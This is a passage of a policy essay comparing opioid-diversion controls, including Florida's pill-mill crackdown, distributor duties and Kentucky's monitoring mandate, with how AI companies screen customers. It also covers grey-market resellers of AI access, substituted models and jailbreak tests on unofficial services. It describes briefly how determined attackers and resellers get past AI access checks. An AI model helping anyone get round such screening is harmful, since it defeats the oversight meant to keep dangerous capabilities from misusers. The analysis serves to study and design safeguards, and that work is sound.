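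Volume is more useful when combined with other signs. Kiang and colleagues describe a pharmacy chain that looked for prescribers with a very high volume of opioids, a high proportion of opioids among their prescriptions, and many patients who paid cash. A cutoff at the 98th percentile for volume alone would have selected almost 20,000 of the nearly one million prescribers in the chain's records. The combined criteria selected 42. The chain asked them to justify their prescribing, and only six gave medical reasons, so it stopped filling prescriptions from the other 36. Some of those 36 didn't reply, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that their prescribing was improper.

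A doctor's connections to unusual patients can also be revealing. Every Clalit patient has a registered primary physician, and Kaliner and colleagues found 101 opioid patients who had been registered with at least nine. Most of the 1,453 physicians who prescribed opioids to these patients did so for only one of them, but one physician prescribed for 51.

An AI company that ranked its customers by number of cybersecurity requests would probably find some excellent security firms at the top. It would learn more by checking which heavy users also hide who their own customers are, or are repeatedly linked to accounts it has already banned.

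### Florida's pain clinics

Around 2010, South Florida was the center of a nationwide black market in prescription painkillers. Doctors at storefront pain clinics, called pill mills, sold oxycodone directly to walk-in patients for cash. Florida doctors sold almost 46 million oxycodone tablets in 2010, according to DEA figures reported by Medical Xpress (2012). *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) reports that 98 of the 100 US physicians who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices that year were in Florida.

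This business model got around several safeguards. Doctors sold the pills themselves, so no separately licensed pharmacist checked the prescriptions. Cash payments kept the purchases out of insurers' records, and Florida's monitoring program was not yet collecting data. The clinic earned more with every sale, so careful examinations would only have slowed its business.

Florida and the federal government responded with a series of measures over two and a half years.

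| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | Pain clinics have to register with the state |
| February 2010 | The DEA and Florida police begin a joint investigation of clinics |
| October 2010 | The state expands its rules for clinics |
| February 2011 | Police raid clinics across the state, make arrests and seize assets |
| July 2011 | The legislature bans doctors from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices |
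| September 2011 | Dispensers have to report to the new monitoring program |
| July 2012 | The state expands its rules for wholesale distributors |

Tablet sales by doctors fell 97% in a year, to 1.2 million in 2011. Johnson and colleagues report that about 250 clinics had closed by 2013, and that the number of high-volume oxycodone dispensers fell from 98 in 2010 to 13 in 2012 and zero in 2013. Oxycodone overdose deaths fell from 1,516 in 2010 to 735 in 2012. Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 3,201 to 2,666, even though some users switched to heroin.

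Oxycodone prescriptions fell by 24% over the same two years, less than half the percentage decline in oxycodone deaths. This is probably partly because the prescription figures came from retail pharmacies and left out the pills that clinics sold directly.

Other things changed too. In late 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, introduced a version that was harder to abuse. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* notes that opioid distribution began to fall at about the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, which had adopted their monitoring programs in very different years. Florida's death rate declined steadily from 2011, with no sudden drop after any one measure.

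Comparing Florida with another state helps separate the effects of Florida's actions from national trends. In *Opioid overdose deaths and Florida's crackdown on pill mills*, Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues (2016) estimated how many people would have died if Florida's death rate had changed as North Carolina's did. They concluded that the laws and raids prevented 1,029 deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months. The estimated benefit grew each year, from 0.6 deaths per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.0 in 2012. This is fairly good evidence, but North Carolina never had a pill mill industry like Florida's, so the new OxyContin may have had a larger effect in Florida.

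*Effect of Florida's Prescription Drug Monitoring Program and Pill Mill Laws* (2015) seems to contradict these results. Using Georgia as a comparison, it estimates that after a year the laws had reduced opioid prescriptions by 1.4% and total opioid volume by 2.5%. But the study followed a fixed group of prescribers, patients and retail pharmacies, so it would have missed much of what happened when a clinic closed or stopped selling pills. It is good evidence that ordinary doctors hardly changed their prescribing. The reductions occurred only among the prescribers and patients with the highest volumes, as they should under a targeted policy.

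Penn LDI's research summary *Securing Abandoned Houses May Prevent Fatal Opioid Overdoses* describes a similar pattern in Medicare data from states with pain-clinic laws. Deaths fell by more than expected from the reduction in prescribing, presumably because the lost prescriptions were unusually dangerous.

The economist Adam Soliman studied what happens when the DEA acts against a single supplier. He explains in an American Economic Association interview, *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), that removing one rogue doctor reduced the opioids dispensed in a county by about 10%. The reduction grew over time, and dispensing in nearby areas did not rise to offset it. The street price of diverted pills rose by 30% to 40%. When the DEA acted against a pharmacy, however, sales rose a little farther away and canceled out the local decline. A former DEA official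 suggested to Soliman that rogue doctors tend to work alone, while rogue pharmacies belong to larger criminal networks, but Soliman couldn't test this.

Florida's clinics seem to have behaved more like the pharmacies. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that operators moved to Georgia, which went from 10 pain clinics in 2010 to as many as 140 three years later. Taking away one doctor's registration doesn't close a chain of clinics, because the owner can hire another doctor in another state. The ban on office dispensing did more. It still let doctors prescribe oxycodone, but it removed the profit on each pill by requiring someone else to sell it.

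### Distributors that don't ask

Florida's clinics bought their tablets from registered distributors, who could see how much each customer ordered. *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals case, shows that a distributor can look for suspicious orders, as the law requires, and still fail to report them.

Masters, a distributor in Ohio, used software to hold any order that was unusually large, unusually frequent, or outside the customer's normal pattern. Employees were supposed to investigate the held orders, but they often released them without a proper inquiry, or deleted or reduced them so that they no longer stood out. They reported very few to the DEA. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and the court upheld the decision. Once the software had held an order, Masters had to report it unless an investigation dispelled the suspicion.

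Reducing an order keeps some pills off the market, but it also hides the fact that a pharmacy asked for too many. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model (fallback) similarly limits the immediate harm, but an AI company that does this without reviewing the flag afterwards would be making the same mistake.

*Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* examines the federal government's stricter enforcement of these duties from 2008. In the average county that saw enforcement, opioid shipments fell by 20% for three years. Actions against distributors mainly reduced shipments to pharmacies and clinics with suspicious ordering patterns, so distributors could evidently identify problem customers when they had a strong enough incentive.

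Lawsuits gave distributors a stronger reason to refuse orders, but they came late. In 2022 the three largest US distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle opioid claims by states and local governments, long after most of the disputed shipments.

### Done and the subscription prescription

Done was a telehealth company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), often with Adderall and other Schedule II stimulants. Patients paid a monthly fee. Federal prosecutors said Done limited the time and information clinicians had for a first appointment, discouraged follow-up appointments, and used an automatic refill system to continue prescriptions. They said the prescriptions totaled more than 40 million pills and Done's revenue was over $100 million. In November 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Done's founder and its clinical president of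 conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud.

Done's clinicians were licensed and many of its patients had ADHD, but the company's income depended on continuing prescriptions, and each follow-up appointment cost money and might end a prescription. Managers who had never met a patient could influence thousands of medical decisions by changing what the software made easy and what the company would pay for.

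AI companies also sell subscriptions and design the software they use to approve requests. If a manager set a target for how quickly staff approve applications, or raised a classifier's threshold after a large customer complained, that could have much the same effect as ordering staff to let a dangerous customer in.

### The market in resold AI access

Unauthorized middlemen also resell access to AI models without checking customers at all. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market built around "transfer stations," servers outside China that forward customers' requests to a model and send back the answers. The market has several layers, and few participants operate in more than one or two.

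| Layer | What it does | Rough counterpart in drug diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Account suppliers | Obtain accounts in bulk, along with whatever they need to pass sign-up checks | Recruiters of sham patients |
| Transfer stations | Pool the accounts, forward requests and collect payment | Pill mills |
| Secondary resellers | Buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals | Street dealers |
| Customers | Use the model for their own work or in their own products | Drug users |

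Most of the customers are ordinary. Qian lists students, professors, technology workers, hobbyists and companies. Many of them want help with programming and can't buy Claude legally where they live. They typically pay 70% to 90% less than the official price.

Resellers can offer discounts this large because their supply is cheap or stolen. It comes from free trial credits, educational discounts, shared flat-rate subscriptions and stolen payment cards. Resellers can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Customers' conversations are another source of income because they are valuable for training other models, including through the distillation campaigns described earlier. Several developers told Qian that most of the real profit comes from these records, but Qian couldn't verify that resellers systematically sell them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*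 cautions that Qian's account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

Willison (2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who also found resellers relying on free trials and stolen cards. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found more than half a dozen similar services advertising in underground forums and on messaging platforms. One charged 5% to 15% of the official price, and a configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. Another had fewer than 1,000. Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger.

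Legitimate companies unintentionally subsidize this trade when they use credits to compete for customers. According to Okta, Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in cloud credits, and Anthropic also gives credits to startups. One reseller said its low prices came from startup credits. A company that wants to sign up new businesses quickly has some reason not to examine each one closely.

Qian goes too far in arguing that the reseller, not the AI company, controls how the model is run for these customers. If a request really reaches Claude, Anthropic still runs the model, and its classifiers can still block the answer. But Anthropic can no longer connect the request to a person, which account review depends on. Closing an account doesn't help for long either, because suppliers can replace a banned one within hours, according to Qian.

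### Paying for one model and getting another

Customers of these services can't be sure what they are buying. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

The researchers tested three services, though people sometimes describe this as an audit of 17. They requested eight models from each, for 24 combinations. They sent questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) failed to match the model that the service advertised, and another three matched it poorly. When the researchers tried the method on systems they had set up themselves, it reported a substitution in 3% of cases where there was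 none and missed 5% of actual substitutions.

Of the 11 failures, only four matched a model from a different developer. For example, two services apparently answered requests for GPT-5 with a small open-weight model. The other seven matched a relative of the advertised model, and a few of those were more capable than the one the customer had ordered, which looks more like careless routing than fraud.

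The most widely repeated result is also harder to interpret than it seems. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through the official service and about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones, yet the identity test matched all three to the correct model. Something was clearly wrong with the unofficial services, and a doctor would be foolish to rely on them, but the evidence doesn't show that they used a different model.

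Even a suspicious customer would have trouble proving a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that statistical tests of a model's answers require many queries and fail to detect subtle substitutions.

Someone who buys what looks like oxycodone on the street may get fentanyl, which is far stronger. In 2024, DEA laboratory tests found that about half of the counterfeit pills containing fentanyl held a potentially lethal dose. Counterfeits therefore make a pharmacy's refusal more dangerous for the person refused. A fake AI model, by contrast, is usually weaker than the real one, so a buyer who wants help with a weapon may get worse help and leave a record of the request with a stranger. Honest buyers suffer most, especially if they rely on the answers or paste in confidential work.

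A weaker model isn't necessarily a safer one, though. When the researchers sent harmful requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, the unofficial services' answers were sometimes more harmful than the official service's and sometimes less.

### What AI developers gain and lose

Anthropic's action against resellers is only weak evidence that it would turn away a profitable customer. Stolen cards, free credits and shared subscriptions cost the company money, so stopping the resellers served both its commercial interest and public safety. A harder test is whether it would refuse a large customer whose work is somewhat worrying but who pays full price, as a pill mill's customers did.

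An illustration shows how the incentives can diverge. Suppose a company expects $10 million in profit from a group of customers, and there is a one in a thousand chance that one of them will use the model to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, ten times the profit, so the company should turn the group away. But suppose courts would make the company pay only 5% of the damage on average, because the model's role is hard to prove or the damages exceed what it can pay. Its expected cost is then $5 million, and accepting the group is profitable. In general, the company gains by saying yes whenever

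profit > probability of disaster × damage × share the company pays

even though everyone else would be better off if the share were 100%.

Reputational damage increases the share of the harm that falls on the company, perhaps by a lot. A developer whose model helped to kill people could lose customers, employees and the goodwill of governments, whether or not a court found it liable. But its reputation suffers only if the public learns of its role. If a thief uses several models and hides the evidence, no company's name may ever appear in the news. Concern for reputation can also lead a company to say yes. It may refuse an independent biologist because it loses almost nothing by doing so, but find reasons to accept a similar request from a large corporation.

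Competition makes each refusal more expensive. Kaliner and colleagues worry that if one Israeli health fund supervises opioids more strictly than the others, patients will move to a less strict one. An AI company that refuses a customer may likewise lose the revenue to a rival with fewer checks. A rule for every company would remove this excuse for saying yes, and a responsible company might prefer such a rule to acting alone.

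### Who checks the AI companies

A doctor who prescribes recklessly may have to answer to a state medical board, the DEA, insurers and pharmacies. AI companies mostly decide for themselves who gets access and whether their own staff decided well.

The US government became much more involved in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

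This kind of review is closer to deciding which schedule a drug belongs in than to inspecting a pharmacy. Testing a model before release can show what it can do, but the company makes most of its decisions about customers afterwards. The White House memo on distillation from April 2026, which Qian discusses, concerns customers more directly. But it treats AI companies mainly as victims of foreign fraud and offers them help, whereas drug law holds distributors responsible for the customers they supply.

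In Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, the government helps to review applicants. This makes sense for a small number of very sensitive customers, because intelligence agencies may know that an apparently ordinary firm is a front for a foreign state. But helping to choose customers is different from checking the company's choices. An agency that approved a customer would find it awkward to investigate that approval later, and some agencies may want the same capabilities for themselves.

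The argument for outside supervision rests mainly on cases like Masters. The company had working software and a written duty to investigate, but its employees still let orders through. Outsiders could not have known this from the software alone. An AI company can likewise have an excellent published access policy and good classifiers while its staff routinely clear the flags on its biggest accounts. An outsider with the authority to inspect the records could discover this, and employees who expected an inspection would have a reason to investigate the flags.

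But outside supervisors have a poor record in some respects. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had raised its production quota for oxycodone by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising. Supervisors can also be too harsh. Libby's *Treating Doctors as Drug Dealers*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the DEA's campaign against painkiller abuse led to the prosecution of well-meaning doctors, discouraged frank conversations with patients and scared other doctors out of treating pain. Florida's experience suggests that enforcement can avoid much of this harm by concentrating on the worst suppliers, but Johnson and colleagues had no data on whether patients in pain lost treatment there.

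AI supervision has problems of its own. Inspectors would need to read at least some private conversations, and few officials know enough about virology or software vulnerabilities to judge them. A government that can delay an AI model's release can also use that power to reward friends or punish critics, and secrecy makes such abuse harder to rule out. As of early November 2026, the Trump administration would not release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

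These objections are strongest against a government office that approves customers or models at its own discretion, and have less force against an audit of decisions a company has already made, under published standards and with a right of appeal. An auditor could begin as the DEA did with Masters, by taking accounts that the company's own software had flagged and finding out what the staff did next. The sample should include many of the company's largest customers, because the company has the strongest financial reason to keep them.

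## What prescription monitoring changed: information and inconvenience

States built prescription monitoring programs to give prescribers and pharmacists information that patients might not share. The programs reduced opioid prescribing once doctors had to use them. But in the most closely studied case, doctors seem to have prescribed less mainly because looking patients up was a nuisance, and only partly because of what they learned. AI access programs also combine inconvenience with record-keeping, and the two stop different people.

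### Three copies of every prescription

California created the first monitoring program in 1939, and eight other states had followed by 1988, according to *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department*. These early programs ran on paper and mainly supplied reports to law enforcement. Some states made doctors write prescriptions for Schedule II drugs on triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, gave one to the pharmacy and sent the third to a state agency.

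California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas still used these forms when Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) found that OxyContin distribution was about 50% lower in those states in the years after the launch. It attributed the difference to what NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use* calls "paperwork." Some of the effect was indirect. According to Penn Today, Purdue's internal documents described the forms as a barrier to sales, and one recommended promoting the drug only to doctors in other states.

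Triplicate forms gave doctors no information about the patient, so better information can't explain why doctors who had to use them prescribed less. Penn Today instead cites the hassle of handling and storing the forms and doctors' worry about officials watching what they prescribed.

### Databases that few doctors opened

Electronic databases removed the inconvenience. Pharmacies sent in the records, so doctors could go on prescribing exactly as before, and most did. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that a year after Florida's database opened, fewer than one in ten of the state's physicians had even created a login. Two years after Rhode Island let prescribers search its database, officials estimated that prescribers did so for only 10% of prescriptions. Some states didn't let prescribers see the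 records at all, or made it illegal for the program to warn them about a patient.

Buchmueller and Carey measured the effect of prescription monitoring programs using a random 5% sample of people with Medicare drug coverage, about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. They compared changes in states that introduced a program with changes over the same period in states that did not. In the seventeen states that introduced a program without requiring anyone to consult it, none of the study's measures of misuse improved.

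Ten other states passed mandates. Use of the databases rose sharply, and this time patients' behavior changed too. In New York, daily database searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

| Measure, per half-year | Change under a mandate |
|---|---|
| Opioids from five or more pharmacies | −16% |
| Four or more visits to a doctor as a new patient | −14% |
| Opioids from five or more prescribers | −8% |
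| Overlapping prescriptions for the same opioid | −6% |
| More than seven months' supply of opioids in six months | −5% (borderline significance) |
| Any opioid prescription | −2.4% |
| Average dose above 120 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent a day | No change |

These are moderate effects on rare behavior. Only 2.3% of the people taking opioids had five or more prescribers, so an 8% reduction means about two fewer such patients per thousand people taking opioids. The lack of change at very high doses makes sense if many of those patients had a regular doctor who already knew what they were taking. Among people with more than seven months' supply, a third used a single prescriber, who would have learned little from the database.

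As a check, Buchmueller and Carey looked at statins and antidepressants, which the mandates shouldn't affect, and found no change. They couldn't detect a fall in opioid poisonings, which depend partly on what people take when a doctor turns them down.

Mandates in Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required a check only if the prescriber was already suspicious, while those in five other states, including Kentucky and New York, required one for nearly every patient. The broad mandates had the largest effects on the quantity of opioids. That could be because doctors learned about patients who had seemed trustworthy, or because every opioid prescription became more trouble to write.

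Studies of other insurers found effects of a similar size. *Assessing The Impact Of State Policies For Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2018) used a large commercial insurance database and linked comprehensive mandates to a 6% to 9% fall in opioid prescriptions with a high risk of misuse and overdose. The effect grew over time, especially from the second year. For Medicaid, UKNow's *Health Policy Researcher Finds Drug Monitoring Reduces Opioid Prescriptions, Medicaid Costs* reports reductions of up to 10% in opioid prescriptions and spending.

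In the commercial insurance study, laws that let doctors delegate the search to office staff had about as large an effect as mandates on some outcomes. Delegation makes checking easier for doctors, so if it reduces risky prescribing, that suggests mandates work at least partly through the information doctors get. The evidence isn't strong, though, because Buchmueller and Carey found no significant effect from delegation in states without a mandate.

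### When did a program start?

Many older studies found that monitoring programs had no effect. *Evaluating the impact of prescription drug monitoring program implementation* lists two that compared states, one with data up to 2005 and the other up to 2008, and neither found an overall effect on the amount of opioids dispensed. Doctors could ignore the databases in those years, which may be enough to explain the results, but studies of this kind also have a problem with dates.

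A state may pass a prescription monitoring law in one year, open its prescription database to doctors in another, and require them to use it several years later. Horwitz, Davis and colleagues (2021) had lawyers research all three dates for each state, then linked the dates to claims from a 40% sample of Medicare beneficiaries. Their dates differed from those in commonly used legal databases, and the estimated effects of a program varied with the kind of date and the legal database it came from. Laws that required doctors to search the prescription database had the largest effects.

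Suppose a program cuts prescribing by 10% as soon as doctors start using it, two years after the law passes. If a researcher dates the program from the law's passage and follows the state for four years, half of that time comes before the program could have had any effect. The average reduction will look like 5%, which could easily be too small to distinguish from random variation. A study can also underestimate the effect if a state in the comparison group already has a working program, because that state's decline in prescribing will look like part of the national trend.

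So the older null results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but inaccurate dates probably don't explain all of them. Buchmueller and Carey repeated their test of voluntary programs, assuming each took six months to become useful, and still found no benefit.

Before Kentucky's prescription monitoring mandate took effect in July 2012, prescribers and pharmacists requested 60,000 to 70,000 patient records a month. Requests then rose fivefold, according to *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?*, which compares Kentucky with Indiana.

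### Kentucky's emergency departments

Kentucky required prescribers to register with its database and check it before prescribing any Schedule II drug or any product containing hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller. It made exceptions for true emergencies and for care around surgery, but not for small prescriptions. The share of licensed prescribers who had registered rose from about a third to 95% within a few months.

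*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) tries to separate two effects of this law. The law gave doctors information, but it also imposed a hassle cost, meaning the time and trouble of a control apart from any information it supplies. The paper first uses private insurance records of 16 million emergency department visits by adults under 65 between 2006 and 2016 to compare Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate. Emergency departments suit this question because patients there can't pick a doctor known to prescribe freely. The doctors are also busy, so the hassle matters, and they rarely know the patient, so the information is valuable.

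The method depends on dividing patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. If a patient had not, the database contained nothing that should make a doctor refuse. Any fall in prescribing to these patients must therefore have another cause, presumably the hassle. Patients who had filled a prescription faced the same hassle, but the search could also count against them. So, for patients with similar conditions,

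effect of information = fall among patients with a recent prescription − fall among patients without one

The results, in percentage points of emergency visits that led to an opioid prescription, were as follows.

| Patients | Share of visits | Total fall | Due to hassle | Due to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent opioid prescription | 62% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Recent opioid prescription | 38% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
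| All | 100% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Before the mandate, 26% of visits led to an opioid prescription. That share fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 9%. Among patients with a recent prescription, information explains 1.9 points of the fall, which is just over half. But those patients made only 38% of visits, so information contributes 0.38 × 1.9, or about 0.7 points, to the overall fall. That is 31% of it, and hassle explains the other 69%.

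Doctors did use the information from prescription monitoring. Prescribing fell by nearly 9 percentage points, or 20%, for patients who had recently used at least three prescribers or pharmacies.

The hassle might have kept opioids from people who needed them, so Alpert and colleagues sorted visits by diagnosis to check. Doctors generally consider opioids appropriate for fractures and kidney stones, and generally inappropriate for headaches, sprains and low back pain. Among patients with no recent prescription, the mandate made no difference to those with fractures or kidney stones. About 65% of them got opioids, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.63 percentage points. Prescribing for the other conditions fell by 4.5 points, because many doctors decided that an opioid for something like a sore back wasn't worth the trouble of looking up the patient.

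### How firm is the 69%?

In a second calculation, Alpert and colleagues worked out information's share of the fall in prescribing for each type of condition and then averaged the shares. This gives about 50% each for hassle and information. But fractures and kidney stones, which account for only 6% of visits, supply more than half of information's total in that average. Total prescribing for these conditions fell by only 0.35 points, and dividing by such a small number makes information's share enormous. Adding up the percentage points across the three types of condition instead gives information a share of about 27%, close to the original figure.

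A more serious uncertainty is what makes up the 69%. The method estimates the effect of information about the patient and attributes everything else to hassle. The American Economic Association's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Opioids* (2024) takes the fall among patients with no recent prescriptions as a sign that doctors found checking a burden, but some doctors may have prescribed less because the mandate reminded them that the state was monitoring their prescribing. Kentucky could refer prescribers who didn't comply to its medical licensing board. Patients without a recent prescription who did get opioids also received about 5% fewer days' worth, which hassle can't directly explain, since the doctor had already done the search. Alpert and colleagues think that fear of monitoring had a limited effect because the database had existed since 1999. The experience with triplicate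 forms suggests that the effect could have been larger.

The split also assumes that hassle affects both groups of patients equally once their conditions are similar. If doctors were already inclined to refuse people who looked like regular opioid users, a small nuisance might have changed more of those decisions, and some of the effect attributed to information would really be due to hassle. The evidence also comes from only one state, Kentucky. To see how often chance alone would produce a change as big as Kentucky's, the researchers treated each of the 34 comparison states as if it had passed a mandate. The overall result passed most versions of this test but not the strictest.

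The comparison with Indiana supports the general picture. It covers every controlled prescription filled in the two states, including those paid for in cash. The average Kentucky prescriber cut the number of patients receiving opioids by 19%. The number fell by one-third among patients using several prescribers or pharmacies, as one would expect if doctors were reading the records. But it also fell by 12% among patients who filled a single prescription and none in the next quarter, who are generally at low risk. Doctors who had seldom prescribed opioids became 41% less likely to prescribe any, apparently because registering wasn't worth it for a few patients a year.

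Ukert and Polsky (2023), in *How Do “Must-Access” Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Address Opioid Misuse?*, applied the same method to several states. They also found that hassle explained most of the initial fall in prescribing after an emergency visit, but that information explained most of the longer-term reduction. That seems plausible, because the longer someone takes opioids, the more records the database has on them.

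Mandates don't always change prescribing. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 600,000 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 and over, in 21 states that introduced mandates in 2017 or 2018 and 10 that had none. The share of patients who went home with an opioid prescription barely changed (−0.6 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 0.6), even among patients who had recently taken opioids. However, prescriptions for more than a week became less common in the five states with the strictest mandates. As with a fracture, the need for pain relief after surgery may be plain enough that surgeons will put up with searching the database. They may also think their patients are unlikely to be doctor shopping. Medicare claims don't show whether the surgeons checked the database.

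Australia offers a rough test of the effect of information when most of the inconvenience is removed. In Victoria, the monitoring program commonly works inside the software doctors already use to prescribe. A pop-up alerts the doctor when there is something to review, and one click opens the record. Picco and colleagues found that when the program started in April 2019, with voluntary use, the rate of patients seeing four or more prescribers dropped by 15.4% relative to the expected rate. There was no further immediate drop when use became compulsory a year later.

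The opposite happened in the United States, and the obvious explanation is that Victorian doctors received the warning without having to look for it. But they may have started early because they knew a mandate was coming, and the compulsory phase began just as the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting medical care. Most of the episodes also involved several doctors at one clinic, so part of the drop may only reflect patients going back to seeing the same doctor.

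### Why a nuisance can improve decisions

Suppose a doctor prescribes an opioid whenever its expected benefit to the patient, *v*, is at least as large as the cost of writing the prescription, *c*. The benefit depends on the patient's condition, minus the risk of misuse. A compulsory search adds a hassle cost *h*, so the doctor now prescribes only if

*v* ≥ *c* + *h*

Patients lose out if their *v* is between *c* and *c* + *h*, which means the drug was barely worth prescribing to them before. A patient with a broken leg has a *v* far above *c* + *h* and gets the same treatment as before. Alpert and colleagues relate this to Nichols and Zeckhauser's (1982) work on how hassle can improve the targeting of social programs. For example, if a free meal requires an hour in line, people who aren't very hungry will tend to stay home, and nobody has to investigate how hungry they are.

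Hassle screens well only if people are more willing to put up with it in the cases that deserve approval. It worked in Kentucky partly because so much prescribing there was doubtful. Before the mandate, 38% of patients with conditions like back pain and headaches were getting opioids. If doctors had already been prescribing only to people who clearly needed the drugs, the same hassle would have done little except waste their time. Doctors lose time either way. Alpert and colleagues cite an estimate that searches take a family doctor 13.5 hours a year, worth $1,664.

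They also warn that making the database quicker to use could undo some of the benefit. They calculate that removing the hassle entirely would raise prescribing for inappropriate conditions by at least 2.8 points, because the database would still give doctors no reason to refuse patients without a recent prescription. They had no data on patients' pain, so they can't say whether the reduction left some people with bad backs in more pain. But patients without a recent prescription made about 15% fewer emergency visits over the following year, which is mildly reassuring.

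### Applications, waits and switches

Getting access to a less restricted AI model is also inconvenient. The paperwork and the wait in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, would deter some people even if nobody reviewed the applications.

To see who would drop out, suppose 10,000 people would use a restricted cybersecurity capability if it were open to everyone, and applying takes each of them $200 worth of time.

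| Group | People | Value of access to each | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 9,000 | $50 | No |
| Security professionals | 990 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Casual troublemakers | 8 | $50 | No |
| Determined attackers | 2 | $50,000 | Yes |

The application removes eight of the ten people who would misuse the model and leaves the company with 992 people to examine instead of 10,000. But the two remaining misusers are the determined attackers, and misusers are now about one in 500 users, up from one in 1,000. Raising the cost to $2,000 wouldn't change any of this, and raising it to $10,000 would drive away all the professionals but keep the attackers.

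Kentucky's mandate worked better than an application form would because the hassle fell on doctors, who were deciding how much each patient would benefit. An application form puts the hassle on the person who wants access, so persistence shows how much applicants want the model, but not what they want it for. Kentucky would probably have had much worse results if it had made patients fill out the forms. Someone addicted to opioids might have completed them all, while someone with a broken wrist might have given up.

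Waiting times could even hold up legitimate users while letting attackers through. A week's delay has some value because it will stop a person acting on impulse. But a group that plans an attack for months can apply early and lose nothing, while a hospital whose network is under attack today may need help within the hour.

A switch that is off by default comes closer to the Kentucky arrangement, provided that someone other than the user has to turn it on. A manager who knows what each member of a security team does can enable access for the three people who test live systems and not bother for the rest. OpenAI's reduced refusals work this way. At Anthropic, it depends on how the customer connects to the model. On the Team, Max and Pro plans, approval gives the whole organization access. Through some cloud services, access covers all of the customer's workspaces once the customer has linked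 its cloud account. On Google Cloud's agent platform, customers have to link each project, turn on the approved access level, and then turn on data sharing for every model and location they use. The amount of screening a customer gets therefore seems to depend more on how the cloud services are built than on how dangerous the work is.

The timing of the hassle also matters. Kentucky's doctors registered once but had to keep searching as they prescribed to new patients. Registration drove out doctors who rarely prescribed opioids and had accounted for very little of the supply. Searching made doctors reconsider prescribing for each patient with a sore back. AI access programs rely mostly on a one-time step. Anthropic asks each organization to apply only once, and its staff can then send any number of requests without further paperwork. This discourages a small laboratory with two questions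 a year but hardly affects a heavy user.

A company could add a small, repeated inconvenience to the riskiest tasks, for example by making users name the target and the reason before each attack on a live system. An honest tester with a signed contract can do this in a minute. The effect would probably be weaker than in Kentucky, because a dishonest user can have an AI model write a plausible reason in seconds. But the company could check the answers afterwards, so the requirement may be more useful for the information it provides than for the inconvenience it causes.

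Resellers make every kind of one-time hassle less of a deterrent. A reseller who puts $1,000 worth of effort into getting an account approved and then sells access to 500 people can cover that effort by charging each of them $2, which even the casual troublemakers in the example would pay.

### Keeping records and reading them

If inconvenience doesn't stop a determined attacker, the company has to rely on what it can learn from the attacker's conduct. Anthropic's program normally requires data retention and human review for this purpose.

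Keeping records of requests lets a company compare a flagged request with what the same user asked last week, or find out after an attack which account was used to help with it. Human reviewers can notice things a classifier might miss, such as a client's name that matches an approved testing contract. They can also clear users the classifier flagged by mistake.

Seventeen states collected prescription data that few doctors looked at, which shows that keeping records is not enough. An AI company that stores every conversation but leaves its staff to search them when they feel suspicious is also making monitoring voluntary. Victoria's pop-ups are a better model because they show the relevant history to the person making the decision at the time they make it. An AI company could do the same by sending a reviewer each flag together with the user's earlier flags and the work described in the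 application.

Checking records doesn't help with newcomers, who have no history to find. In Kentucky, 62% of patients had no recent opioid prescription, so the database gave doctors no reason to refuse them. An attacker who opens a new account, asks a few careful questions and leaves likewise has no history that would justify a refusal. Ukert and Polsky's finding that information matters more over the long term suggests that retaining records will be most useful against misuse that takes weeks or months.

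Retention may also deter people, and unlike a form, it would mainly deter those the company wants to keep out. An hour of paperwork is no more of a burden to an attacker than to anyone else, but a permanent record is a much greater risk to someone planning a crime than to someone doing ordinary work.

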